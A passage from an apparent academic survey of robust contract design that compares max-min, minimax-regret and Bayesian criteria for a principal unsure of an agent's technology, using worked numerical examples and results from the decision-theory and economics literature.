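Milnor's proof shows where the pessimism of the max-min criterion comes from. He first uses symmetry, column duplication and the irrelevance of other options to show that only an option's highest and lowest payoffs can matter. By symmetry, an option that pays 0, 0 and 10 in three states is as good as one that pays 0, 10 and 0. By convexity, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. The coin toss has expected payoffs of 0, 5 and 5, so an option that ranges from 0 to 5 is at least as good as one that ranges from 0 to 10. Since it cannot be better, the two tie. Repeating this step shrinks the highest payoff towards zero without changing the option's rank, so the rank depends only on the lowest payoff.

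The corresponding proof for minimax regret uses full independence. Mixing every option with the same state-by-state payoffs can make the best available payoff equal in all states, and by independence this doesn't change the ranking. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so the option with the highest worst-case payoff has the smallest maximum regret. But adding an option that beats all the others in some state raises the best available payoff there, which can reverse the ranking of the existing options.

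Stoye (2011) characterises all three criteria in a single framework and confirms that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over max-min. A principal who gives up independence may be able to raise her guarantee by randomising over contracts, which could never raise a Bayesian's expected payoff. If she gives up the irrelevance of other options, her ranking of two contracts can depend on a third that she will not offer. Nehring quotes Kenneth Arrow's conclusion from Milnor's results that "every proposed ordering principle contradicts at least one reasonable axiom." The axioms therefore show which properties each criterion gives up, but they do not show that max-min is the only reasonable choice.

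### From the axioms to contracts

The contracting problem has the form these theorems require. Each technology is a state, and each contract gives the principal an expected payoff in each state. Stoye's framework likewise has objective probabilities within each possible model of the world but no probabilities over the models.

However, the axioms give no reason to put the boundary between the layers where Carroll does. His principal knows the exact distribution of output for each known action but has no probabilities for the rest of the technology. Someone so ignorant of the agent's other options might well be unsure about the familiar ones too. Suppose that in the running example she knows only that the productive action yields at least 90 on average, still at a cost of 4. The best share for her to offer the agent rises from 0.2 to about 0.21, and her guarantee falls from 64 to about 56.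 Both versions are compatible with the axioms, as is one in which she has probabilities for everything, so the boundary has to be chosen by judging what she actually knows.

The axioms also require the principal to rank every possible way of attaching payoffs to technologies, such as a bet that pays 10 if the agent has a costless action with an expected output of 80. No contract that depends only on output creates this bet. A principal with firm views about commissions and bonuses may have no view about the bet, in which case she does not satisfy the first axiom.

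Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's result also requires the possible payoffs in different states to overlap. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Max-min prefers a plan that earns 1 and 10 to a plan that earns 0 and 20, because it compares the plans only by their recession payoffs. But a rule that compares plans only by their boom payoffs also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. The symmetry axiom does not rule it out because no payoff occurs in both states.

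Puppe and Schlag prove that max-min is again the only criterion that fits if the payoff ranges of all states overlap and the decision maker also satisfies certainty independence. The ranges overlap in the running example because, in every technology, handing over the whole output leaves the principal 0, while handing over 20 per cent leaves her at least 64. However, their theorem covers only a finite number of states, and Carroll's uncertainty set is infinite.

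### The case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that preferring Ellsberg's known urn is a mistake that theorists should not build into a model of rational choice. They had set out their examples in a draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). They take their test of rationality from a book by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it once someone has explained what it involves. They apply the test to choices that unfold over time.

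An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet pays 10. The decision maker considers every split of the 80 balls possible and values each bet at its expected payoff under the worst split. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the split, so she values it at 6.67. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability only 1/3 if none of the balls is yellow, so she values it at 3.33. She therefore chooses "red or yellow".

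Now someone draws a ball and tells her that it is not yellow, and she may change her bet. She updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule. If there are no red balls, the ball must be black, and if there are 80 red balls, it is black with probability 1/3. So the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on black is now worth 3.33 and a bet on red nothing, so she switches to black.

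She ends up with "black or yellow", the bet she rejected at the start. Both bets would have paid 10 on a yellow ball, so she could have foreseen from the beginning that she would be comparing red with black. Economists call a reversal like this *dynamic inconsistency*. If she paid a small fee for the right to bet on "red or yellow", and could have had "black or yellow" for free, then in every state she would finish with less money than if she had taken "black or yellow" at the start.

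Suppose instead that she foresees the switch. She now values the bet she would end up with after hearing the announcement at 3.33, and a bet she cannot change at 6.67. She would therefore refuse the announcement even though it is free, and would pay up to 3.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd because theorists often justify ambiguity aversion by a lack of reliable information. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes to avoid temptation, but the conflict between her present and future choices comes from how she has chosen to model her uncertainty, which she could change.

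She could also commit to her original plan, but then money she has already spent may affect her choice. Suppose she can pay 3 before the draw to raise her payoff on a yellow ball from 0 to 10. Her best plan is to pay, and to bet on red if the ball is not yellow. This plan is worth $6.67-3=3.67$, against 3.33 for keeping her money and betting on black. If the price is 4, she keeps her money and bets on black. So once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she bets on red if she has paid and on black if she has not, even though the payment is no longer relevant to that choice.

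Other theorists have changed the updating rule to prevent reversals. Hanany and Klibanoff let the decision maker discard any prior that would make her abandon her plan. In the urn example, she drops every prior that gives red a probability below 1/6. Under the remaining priors, red and black are equally good after the announcement, so she has no reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs now depend on what she had planned to do, and that two people with the same priors and information could end up with different beliefs.

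Epstein and Schneider keep ordinary updating but restrict the sets of priors. Their condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to contain any prior formed by combining one member's probabilities of the possible announcements with another member's probabilities after each announcement. The set of priors for the urn fails this condition. With no red balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. With 80 red balls, the probability of black given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Combining the two gives black a probability of 1/9, but the decision maker knows that it is 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that an announcement that the ball is not yellow is not peculiar, and that a theory of rational choice should cover it.

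They explain Ellsberg's choices by habit instead. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. Subjects bring this rule of thumb into laboratories where nobody can manipulate the urn. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which about 80 per cent of subjects were averse to ambiguity. Of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who could not were averse to it. This result fits a mistake better than a considered preference, although it is only a correlation.

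### Nehring's reply

Nehring's response, published in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*, agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. But he does not think the dynamic examples are fatal. If there are good reasons to be averse to ambiguity, then planning under ambiguity may simply be hard, and people may have to get used to it. He also does not accept the ordinary economic notion of belief as the standard, because economists developed it for people with a single prior.

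He proposes to stop requiring a complete ranking. A person with a set of reasonable priors prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected payoff under all of them. If the priors disagree, she suspends judgement. In the urn with 120 balls, "red or yellow" is better than "black or yellow" if there are more than 40 red balls and worse if there are fewer, so she cannot rank them. After the announcement, she updates every prior in the usual way and cannot rank red and black either, so no preference has reversed.

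The decision maker still has to choose, and Nehring argues that she should look for a *robust* choice, one that gives due weight to every reasonable prior. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth $-10$ if some god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its own god exists, $-11$ if another god exists and $-1$ if there is none. If there are $m$ faiths and no reason to favor one, picking one at random has an expected value of $-11+20/m$ if some god exists. With more than 20 faiths, this is worse than the secular life, which is also better if there is no god.

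Someone who still commits to one faith has to treat its god as more likely than all the others, without any evidence. Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice. He does not extend this conclusion to a case with only one faith, because the argument depends on others being available.

Nehring's robust chooser therefore keeps independence but gives up the irrelevance of other options, which groups her with minimax regret rather than max-min. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, similarly identifies perceived ambiguity with failures of the irrelevance axiom. Nehring defends such failures by distinguishing the value of an option from the case for choosing it. For example, what else is in a basket may affect the case for choosing an apple, even though it should not affect the apple's value.

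Nehring tentatively proposes a rule that scores each option under each of the most extreme priors by how close it comes to the best available payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule selects the option whose lowest score is highest. When a person cannot rank two options, this means tossing a fair coin. She would toss a coin between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" before the announcement, and between red and black after it. She would also toss a coin between bets on black and red at the start, so the rule does not reproduce the preference for known odds that began the debate. Nehring expects the rule to prove too simple.

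For a person who insists that other options must not affect her ranking, Nehring derives a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion in which the set of priors is exactly the set she finds reasonable. He calls this a semi-rational response to ambiguity. The result supports max-min as a sensible way for a principal to choose if she wants one fixed ranking of contracts and is willing to give up independence to get it.

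### When the principal can learn

None of these reversals can happen to a principal who signs one contract and never revises it, because she does not update her beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would still object, because they hold that a theory of rational choice must be judged on all its implications, including those for situations a particular person does not face. And many principals do learn something about the agent before they settle the terms.

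Whether this causes trouble depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose the principal allows every prior over technologies and then learns that certain technologies are impossible. The set of all priors is rectangular, since any combination of two priors is another prior. She can choose the contract with the best guarantee over the remaining technologies, as she would have planned beforehand. Free information of this kind never lowers her guarantee. The person facing the urn ran into trouble because she knew the exact probability of black but not the split between red and yellow.

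The problem returns even under total ignorance when the evidence is noisy, as in the example of Wald's policymaker. Before the trial, she plans to follow its verdict. Suppose the verdict favours the programme. If she started with every prior probability between 0 and 1 that the programme is good, her updated probabilities still cover the whole range. Adopting could now bring a loss of 11 and rejecting a loss of 10, so she rejects to limit her worst-case loss. She would also reject after an unfavourable verdict, so the trial is useless and her largest expected loss rises from 2.2 to 10.

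A few months of output from a new agent are noisy evidence in the same way, because different technologies can produce the same figures. If the principal wants to use these figures, she should decide in advance how the contract will respond to each result and keep to that plan.

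## Minimax regret and the choice of benchmark

A principal who plans only for the worst case may turn down every opportunity. In *Robust Capital Budgeting*, a headquarters must decide how much a manager may invest in a project that might produce nothing. Investing nothing is the only way to avoid a loss in that case, so it is the max-min choice, however productive the project might be. Minimax regret avoids this conclusion because it counts the large profit that headquarters would forgo by refusing to invest in an excellent project.

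### What regret measures

*Robust Capital Budgeting* takes its definition of regret, the gap between the full-information payoff and the actual one, from Savage (1951) and Milnor (1954). The principal does not have to feel regret for the criterion to apply. She may never learn what else the agent could have done, but the gap is the same whether or not she does. She may also use the criterion simply to limit how much payoff she can lose through ignorance.

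Computer scientists use "regret" differently in online learning, where a principal offers a contract in each of many rounds and learns from the results. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) compares the principal's total payoff with that of the best fixed contract in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most over the whole sequence of agents.

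This is an easier standard than Savage's if the agents differ. Suppose an output of 100 costs the agent 4 in odd rounds and 40 in even rounds. A principal who knew the cost in each round would keep 96 and 60, an average of 78. The best fixed contract pays 40 in every round and leaves the principal 60.

In online settings, average regret per round also shrinks as the principal learns. In the model of Poiani and colleagues, the agent either works or shirks, and his cost of effort is unknown. If an adversary chooses the sequence of costs, the best possible total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the average per round falls like $T^{-1/3}$. If the unknown cost never changes, the total grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

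Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, also use the term "minimax regret". Their regret grows like $T^{m/(m+1)}$ over $T$ rounds with $m$ possible outcomes, so learning is slower when contracts can depend on more outcomes. *Online Contract Design With Unknown Technology* studies learning when the agent's actions are uncertain. Under Savage's criterion, the principal signs one contract and learns nothing, so her regret does not average out over time.

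### The running example

Suppose the principal offers the agent a share $\alpha$ of output and measures her regret against the best contract of any form for the technology the agent actually has. Her regret can be large in two cases.

Suppose the agent can produce 200 at no cost. A principal who knew this would pay him nothing and keep the full 200. If she has already promised him a share of 0.2, she pays him 40 more than she needed to.

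The principal can incur regret because her contract fails to induce an excellent action. The agent may have an action that yields 200 at a cost slightly above 24. A share of 0.2 would pay him 40 for it and leave him just under 16, which is less than he gets from the known work. If he also has a costless action with an expected output slightly above 80, he takes that instead, and the principal gets about 64. Had she known his actions, she would have paid just over 24 for an output of 200 and nothing for any other output. She would have kept about 176, so her regret is about 112.

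To see that nothing worse can happen, let $m$ be the expected output of the action the agent takes. If he passed up an action that yields 200, it must have cost him at least $\alpha(200-m)$ more than the one he took, because otherwise he would have preferred it. The benchmark is therefore at most $200-\alpha(200-m)$. The principal receives $(1-\alpha)m$, so her regret is at most

$$200(1-\alpha)-(1-2\alpha)m.$$

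When $\alpha$ is below one half, regret is largest at the lowest output the agent would accept. For shares of at least 0.04, that output is $100-4/\alpha$ and the regret is $92+4/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above one half, regret is largest at $m=200$, where it equals $200\alpha$.

| Share | Regret from free output | Regret from a missed action | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8 | 192 | 192 |
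| 0.10 | 20 | 132 | 132 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 112 | 112 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 105.3 | 105.3 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 97.7 | 140 |

The best linear contract by this criterion pays the agent half of output. This is well above the max-min share of 0.2 because a higher share makes the principal less likely to miss a costly action that would have been worth paying for.

However, the principal gives up a lot for a small improvement. Raising the agent's share from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers her largest regret from 112 to 100, but it also lowers her guarantee from 64 to 46. If the agent has no unknown actions, she earns 50 instead of 80.

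The known action also doesn't affect the answer here. If the principal knew of no productive action, a half share would still have a largest regret of 100, and no contract could do better. If a contract pays 100 or more for an output of 200, her regret is at least 100 when the agent can produce that output at no cost. If it pays less than 100, the agent may have an action that yields 200 at a cost just above the payment. He then stays idle, and she misses a surplus of about 100 or more. The max-min criterion would give her no guidance, because it needs a known productive action.

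### Exact solutions with unknown options

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, find the same half share in a different setting. A company has to choose a project and hires an expert to find out which is best. It does not know what information he could obtain or what that would cost him. The benchmark is the *first-best surplus*, the most the company could earn, net of the expert's costs, if it knew everything he knows and controlled what he does.

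The algebra shows why one half is special. Let $v^*$ and $c^*$ be the value and cost of the first-best choice, and let $\hat v$ be the value of what the expert chooses under a share $\alpha$. He could have made the first-best choice, and his own costs are not negative, so $\alpha\hat v\ge\alpha v^*-c^*$. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)\hat v$, which gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\alpha v^*+\frac{1-2\alpha}{\alpha}\,c^*.$$

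At $\alpha=1/2$, the regret bound no longer depends on the unknown cost, and regret is at most half of $v^*$. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme limits regret to a smaller fraction of $v^*$. With $n$ experts, the best contract pays each of them $1/(n+1)$ of the profit, and the bound rises to $n/(n+1)$ of $v^*$. With three experts, the principal keeps a quarter of the profit, and regret may be as much as three quarters of $v^*$.

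The upper bound also holds in ordinary principal-agent problems because linear pay does not depend on what the expert reports. In the running example $v^*$ is at most 200, which again gives 100. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal, unlike Carroll's, does not start with a list of known actions. Their experts may also have to share in losses, which limited liability would rule out unless the principal can always opt out and get zero.

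*Robust Capital Budgeting* solves a problem in which pay cannot depend on output, for instance because the results arrive many years later. The manager enjoys running a large project, and headquarters doesn't know how much she enjoys it or how productive the project is. If headquarters cannot reward her for spending less, the best policy is to cap her spending.

Let $K$ be the available capital, $g$ the highest possible net profit per unit invested, and $b$ the most that headquarters can lose per unit because of the manager's taste for size. Under a cap of $k$, headquarters may miss a profit of $g(K-k)$ or waste $bk$. The two are equal at

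$$k=\frac{g}{g+b}\,K.$$

With capital of 100, a possible net profit of 3 per unit and a possible loss of 1 per unit, the cap is 75 and the largest regret is 75. If the manager has a weak preference for larger investments, headquarters can reduce the largest regret by paying her to invest less. The payment falls as investment rises and reaches zero at the cap, which can be set higher than without payments. If her preference is strong, such payments do not reduce the largest regret.

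### Ratios instead of differences

The earliest use of a regret criterion for contracts compared payoffs by their ratio rather than their difference. *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1978) studies a landlord who does not know how hard a worker finds farming his land. It concludes that the landlord should take half of the output.

In the simplest version, producing $y$ costs the worker $ky^2$, and the landlord does not know $k$. A worker who keeps a share $\alpha$ maximises $\alpha y-ky^2$, so he produces $y=\alpha/(2k)$. The landlord's profit is

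$$(1-\alpha)\frac{\alpha}{2k}.$$

The first-best surplus is the largest value of $y-ky^2$, which is $1/(4k)$. An informed landlord could obtain all of it by paying the worker his cost for producing exactly $1/(2k)$ and nothing otherwise. Dividing profit by this surplus gives

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(2k)}{1/(4k)}=2\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

The ratio does not depend on the unknown $k$, and it is largest at $\alpha=1/2$, where the landlord gets half of the first-best surplus. If $k=0.0025$, for example, the first-best output is 200 at a cost of 100, which leaves a surplus of 100. Under a half share, the worker produces 100 and the landlord keeps 50.

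A ratio is useful here because the unknown $k$ sets the scale of the problem. When $k$ is very large, the surplus is close to zero, so no contract can guarantee a positive profit and the max-min criterion cannot distinguish the half share from paying nothing. Carroll gives this as the reason for using a ratio. Subtracting the profit from the surplus does not work either, because the difference is $\bigl(1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)\bigr)/(4k)$, which grows without limit for every share as $k$ approaches zero.

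If the landlord can offer only linear contracts, he does not need this criterion, because a half share gives him the highest profit for every $k$. The criterion matters once he can also offer bonuses and thresholds, since some of these contracts earn him more than the half share with some workers and less with others. In Hurwicz and Shapiro's 1977 discussion paper, the half share is the only contract with the highest guaranteed ratio, even among contracts with kinks and jumps. The result extends to sets of possible cost functions that contain all the quadratic ones, as long as the others are sufficiently smooth and their slope rises at a non-decreasing rate.

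This result can fail if the landlord knows more about the worker's cost. If he has an upper or lower bound on $k$, some other contract is at least as good as the half share for every possible worker and better for some. The same is true if he knows that cost follows another power of output. With a cost of $ky^3$, for example, the profit from a linear contract is proportional to $(1-\alpha)\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the best share for the worker is one third, whatever $k$ is.

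Quadratic costs also make the ratio work because the cost at the ideal output is always exactly half of what the worker produces, so the surplus is never small relative to the cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that without such a restriction, no contract can guarantee the principal a useful fraction of the surplus. Suppose a piece of information is worth 1. If it costs the expert 0.99, he will obtain it only if the principal pays him almost its whole value. But if it costs him 0.01, paying that much leaves her with almost none of the surplus.

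Chassang showed in 2013 that a bound on costs relative to value restores the guarantee. If the cost is at most 4 per cent of the value, a share of 0.2 secures at least two thirds of the first-best surplus.

In the running example, where the known work limits how bad the outcome can be, the share with the highest guaranteed ratio is about 0.25, which secures roughly 37 per cent of what an informed principal could have earned. So a principal who measures her shortfall as a percentage chooses a share close to the max-min share, while one who measures it in money offers twice as much.

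### When only the costs are uncertain

Regret can be much smaller if the principal is unsure only of what each action costs. Bernasconi and colleagues measure her uncertainty by $\delta$, the largest gap between two possible costs of the same action, with output scaled between 0 and 1. As $\delta$ shrinks, a single contract can keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$.

The contract starts from one that would be optimal for some estimate of the costs. The principal then adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her own profit to the agent's pay, an operation that Bernasconi and colleagues call "linearization". Errors in the cost estimates can make another action more attractive to the agent than she expected, by at most $2\delta$. But he now loses $\varepsilon$ for each unit by which he reduces her original profit, so he will not switch to an action that reduces it by more than $2\delta/\varepsilon$.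 Her total loss is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon,$$

where the second term covers the extra pay. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\delta}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2\delta}$. Applying the same argument in the other direction shows that the benchmark itself changes by no more than this between one set of costs and another, so regret is also of order $\sqrt{\delta}$.

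In the running example, a bonus of 4 for an output of 100 does not induce the agent to work if the known work actually costs 4.5. Adding 1 per cent of the principal's profit of 96 raises the bonus to 4.96. The agent then works at any cost up to that amount, and the principal keeps 95.04.

In some problems the principal cannot improve on a bound of order $\sqrt{\delta}$, even by randomising or offering a menu. This limits the value of additional data, because she has to reduce her uncertainty by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound by a factor of 10. Each of the two methods can still help in particular cases where the other does not.

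The contract with the smallest regret is also hard to compute. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it in general. In some special cases, they find good approximations by replacing the set of possible costs with a finite grid, solving the problem there, and linearising the result.

### A regulator's regret

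In *Robust Regulation of Labour Contracts*, Durandard and Ghersengorin (2025) apply the criterion to a regulator who decides which contracts a firm may offer a worker. The firm and the worker know the technology, including a fixed cost that the firm pays if it produces. The regulator knows only an upper limit $\bar y$ on expected output. The regulator values the firm's profit plus $\theta$ times the worker's surplus, where $\theta \ge 1$.

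They prove that a minimum piece rate gives the smallest possible largest regret. The firm may offer any contract that pays the worker at least the following share of output at every output level:

$$\ell^*=\frac{\theta-1}{2\theta-1}.$$

If the regulator counts the worker's surplus twice as heavily as profit ($\theta=2$), the minimum is one third. As $\theta$ grows, it approaches one half. At $\theta=1$ it is zero, so a regulator who cares only about total surplus should not intervene.

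A high minimum may stop the firm from hiring. A low one lets the firm choose an unproductive action because it can keep more of what that action yields. For a minimum $\ell$ of up to one half, the largest regrets from these two failures are

$$\theta e^{\frac{2\ell-1}{1-\ell}}(1-\ell)\bar y\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta e^{-1/\theta}(1-\ell)\bar y.$$

Raising $\ell$ increases the regret from lost jobs and reduces the regret from unproductive work. The two are equal at $\ell^*$.

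The damage from unproductive work can be large even when good actions are cheap. With $\theta=1$, no minimum, and $\bar y=200$, the worker in the worst case can produce 73.6 on average at no cost and also has a continuous range of more productive actions, up to an output of 200. The costs of these actions rise just fast enough that the firm would earn 73.6 from inducing any of them, so it has no reason to induce more than the free one.

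The most productive action costs the worker only 52.8, but the firm would have to pay him 126.4 to get him to choose it over the less costly ones. Together they could produce a surplus of 147.2, but they produce only half of that.

In this case, each action yields either 0 or 200, with different probabilities. Output is then as uninformative as possible about what the worker did, which makes incentives expensive.

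The limit $\bar y$ multiplies both regrets equally, so it does not affect the piece rate. If the regulator also has bounds on the firm's fixed cost and a lower limit on expected output, a minimum piece rate is still optimal, but the rate generally changes.

### Options the principal will not choose

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option the principal rejects can change her choice between two others. Suppose there are two possible technologies, and the principal's payoffs from contracts A and B are as follows.

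| Contract | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret if only A and B are available | Largest regret if C is also available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

With only A and B available, the best payoff is 6 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Contract A falls short by at most 2 and B by at most 3, so the principal picks A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 9. Now A can fall short by as much as 7, B by 5 and C by 6, so she picks B.

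She switches from A to B when C is added to the shortlist, although she does not choose C and it does not change the payoffs from A or B. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom dropped in Stoye's characterisation of minimax regret. An adviser who prefers B can therefore easily manipulate her by adding C, knowing that she will turn it down. A max-min principal chooses B with or without C on the shortlist.

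One reply is that regret should be measured against every contract the principal could have offered, not just those on the shortlist. If the principal could always have offered C, the benchmark was 6 and 9 from the start, and B has a smaller maximum regret than A whether or not C is on the shortlist. With the benchmark fixed this way, each contract has one score, so adding or removing contracts does not change how the others rank. The running example follows this approach, because its benchmark allows every contract even though the principal chooses only among linear ones.

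This deals with the adviser, but not with every case. Suppose C really was impossible until a change in the law allowed it. The benchmark rises, and she switches from A to B even though she doesn't choose C. She has a reason to switch if her superiors will compare her results with what she could have achieved, since C raises the standard they will apply. If she cares only about the money she receives, it is hard to see why C should matter.

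The choice of benchmark does not affect which contract a Bayesian chooses. Durandard and Ghersengorin point out that minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected payoff, because the full-information payoff does not depend on the decision. Subtracting this benchmark therefore lowers every contract's expected payoff by the same constant.

### What counts as possible

The benchmark depends on which contracts the informed principal could have used. Suppose that in the running example even the informed principal could have offered only linear contracts, perhaps because her company pays everyone by commission. Missing the action at a share of 0.2 then causes less regret, because to induce it she would have had to offer slightly more than 20 per cent of an output of 200, leaving her about 160 instead of 176.

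For a share $\alpha$, the largest regret from missing an action becomes $(1-\alpha)(100+4/\alpha)$, while the largest regret from free output is still $200\alpha$. The two are equal at a share of about 0.36, where each is about 71. Changing the benchmark has therefore lowered the best share from 0.5 to about 0.36, even though the technologies and available contracts are the same as before.

| Criterion | Best share | Guarantee | Payoff if there are no unknown actions |
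|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.20 | 64 | 80 |
| Highest ratio to the best contract of any form | 0.25 | 63 | 75 |
| Smallest regret against the best linear contract | 0.36 | 57 | 64 |
| Smallest regret against the best contract of any form | 0.50 | 46 | 50 |

She also has to decide what the agent could have produced. The max-min share is 0.2 whether the most he could produce is 100 or 10,000, since his worst action has an expected output of only about 80. Regret depends on the ceiling because the ceiling determines how good a missed action could have been. With a ceiling of $Y$ between 100 and 184, and a benchmark that allows every contract, the best share is

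$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{4}{200-Y}}.$$

For ceilings above 184 it stays at one half.

| Highest possible output | Best share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 32 |
| 120 | 0.22 | 48 |
| 160 | 0.32 | 77 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 150 |

When the ceiling is 100, the two criteria agree, because the best action she can miss is the known work. That work is worth 96 whatever share she offers, so the contract with the highest guarantee also has the smallest regret. As the ceiling rises, unknown actions come to influence the contract more than the known work does.

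If the principal cannot put an upper bound on what the agent could produce, every share has unlimited regret and the minimax regret criterion cannot rank them. This bound may be especially hard to estimate when she is unsure what the agent can do.

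## The Bayesian criterion and the problem of the prior

A Bayesian principal can treat very high outputs as possible but unlikely, so they affect her contract only in proportion to their probability, and she does not need a firm upper limit on what the agent could produce. She needs a prior over technologies instead, and most of the dispute about the Bayesian criterion is over whether she can have a sensible one.

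### The case for a prior

One argument for having a single prior is that Savage's axioms require it. The most disputed axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two options give the same result whenever some event does not occur, a person's preference between them should depend only on what they give when it does.

The max-min criterion violates this principle. Suppose contracts A and B earn the same amount from an agent with no hidden actions. There are two other kinds of agent, both with hidden actions. A earns 50 from the first and 90 from the second, while B earns 60 from both. If the common amount is 100, A guarantees 50 and B guarantees 60, so a max-min principal prefers B. If the common amount is 40, both contracts guarantee 40 and she is indifferent. By the sure-thing principle, the common amount should not affect her preference.

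A second argument for using a prior is that it keeps the principal's bets coherent. Suppose she would pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the agent has hidden actions, and 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if he has none. Someone who sells her both collects 120 and pays out 100, so she loses 20 whatever the agent can do. She can avoid such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, by setting prices that match a single prior.

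However, the argument assumes she must take one side of every bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by such a rule. A principal who buys either ticket for at most 40 and sells it for at least 60 is also safe from Dutch books, and those prices fit a set of priors rather than a single prior.

A more practical argument for the Bayesian criterion is that it can use evidence. Even if a thousand earlier agents had no hidden actions, the next one might, so the max-min share in the running example stays at 0.2. A Bayesian can take the thousand cases into account. She can also use noisy evidence, such as the policymaker's trial. If she starts with a probability of one half that the programme is good, a favourable verdict raises it to 0.8. Adopting the programme then has an expected loss of 2.2, compared with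 8 for rejecting it, so she follows the verdict, as she had planned.

### The running example with a prior

Suppose that with probability $p$ the agent has only the two known actions, and that otherwise he also has a costless action that always yields 80. Under a share of 0.04, an agent without the costless action does the known work, and an agent with it produces 80. The principal must offer a share of 0.2 to make the second agent do the known work too.

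| Contract | Payoff without the free action | Payoff with the free action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.04 | 96 | 76.8 | 0 |
| Share of 0.20 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Bonus of 4 for an output of exactly 100 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Other shares only give away more output without changing what the agent does, or else are too low to make the first agent work. Among linear contracts, the principal therefore compares

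$$96p+76.8(1-p)\quad\text{with}\quad 80.$$

The first is larger when $p$ exceeds 1/6, so she offers a share of 0.04 when $p$ is above 1/6 and 0.2 when it is below. If she starts with $p=0.1$, she offers 0.2. If she then receives a reference that is three times as likely for an agent without the free action, Bayes' rule raises $p$ to 1/4, and she lowers the share to 0.04.

If she can use any contract, $p$ no longer matters. A bonus of 4 paid only for an output of 100 gives the agent nothing for producing 80, so he does the known work in both cases (by the tie-breaking rule) and she keeps 96. No contract can earn her more, because 96 is the largest surplus available under either technology.

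But the same bonus guarantees the principal nothing. The agent gains nothing from the known work, so he would prefer any costless action with some chance of producing 100. If that chance is 1 per cent and he otherwise produces nothing, the principal's expected payoff is 0.96.

She can protect herself against such an action by including it in the prior. Suppose she assigns a 1 per cent probability to a costless action that yields 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. She then raises the bonus to about 4.45, just enough to make the agent prefer the known work to this gamble. She earns about 95.55 in every case she has considered, but her guarantee is still below 10, because the agent may have a slightly better gamble.

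A more cautious prior leads to a very different bonus. Suppose she is sure that the agent has a costless gamble that yields 100 with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise, and considers every $q$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a bonus of $b\ge 4$, he works if $q\le 1-4/b$ and gambles otherwise. Her expected payoff is

$$(100-b)\left(1-\frac{8}{b^2}\right),$$

which is largest at a bonus of about 11.5, where it equals about 83. Output is always 0 or 100 in this case, so the bonus works exactly like a share of 0.115. Its guarantee is about 58. The three priors lead to bonuses of 4, 4.45 and 11.5, and a principal who knows only the two original actions has little basis for choosing between them.

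### The size of the prior

These priors were easy to write down because each allowed only a few technologies or a single unknown number. A prior over all possible technologies is much harder to specify.

The set of possible technologies is enormous even in a crude version of the problem. Suppose output is 0, 100 or 200, probabilities come in steps of 10 per cent, and costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. There are then 66 distributions over output and 11 cost levels, which give 726 possible actions. Two of these are the known actions, and the agent may or may not have each of the other 724, so there are $2^{724}$ possible technologies, or about $10^{218}$.

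Carroll showed that a max-min principal gets the same guarantees by considering only technologies that add one action to the known ones, so she can ignore nearly all possible technologies. A Bayesian principal cannot do this, because the chance that the agent will choose an action depends on what else he can do.

### Savage's small worlds

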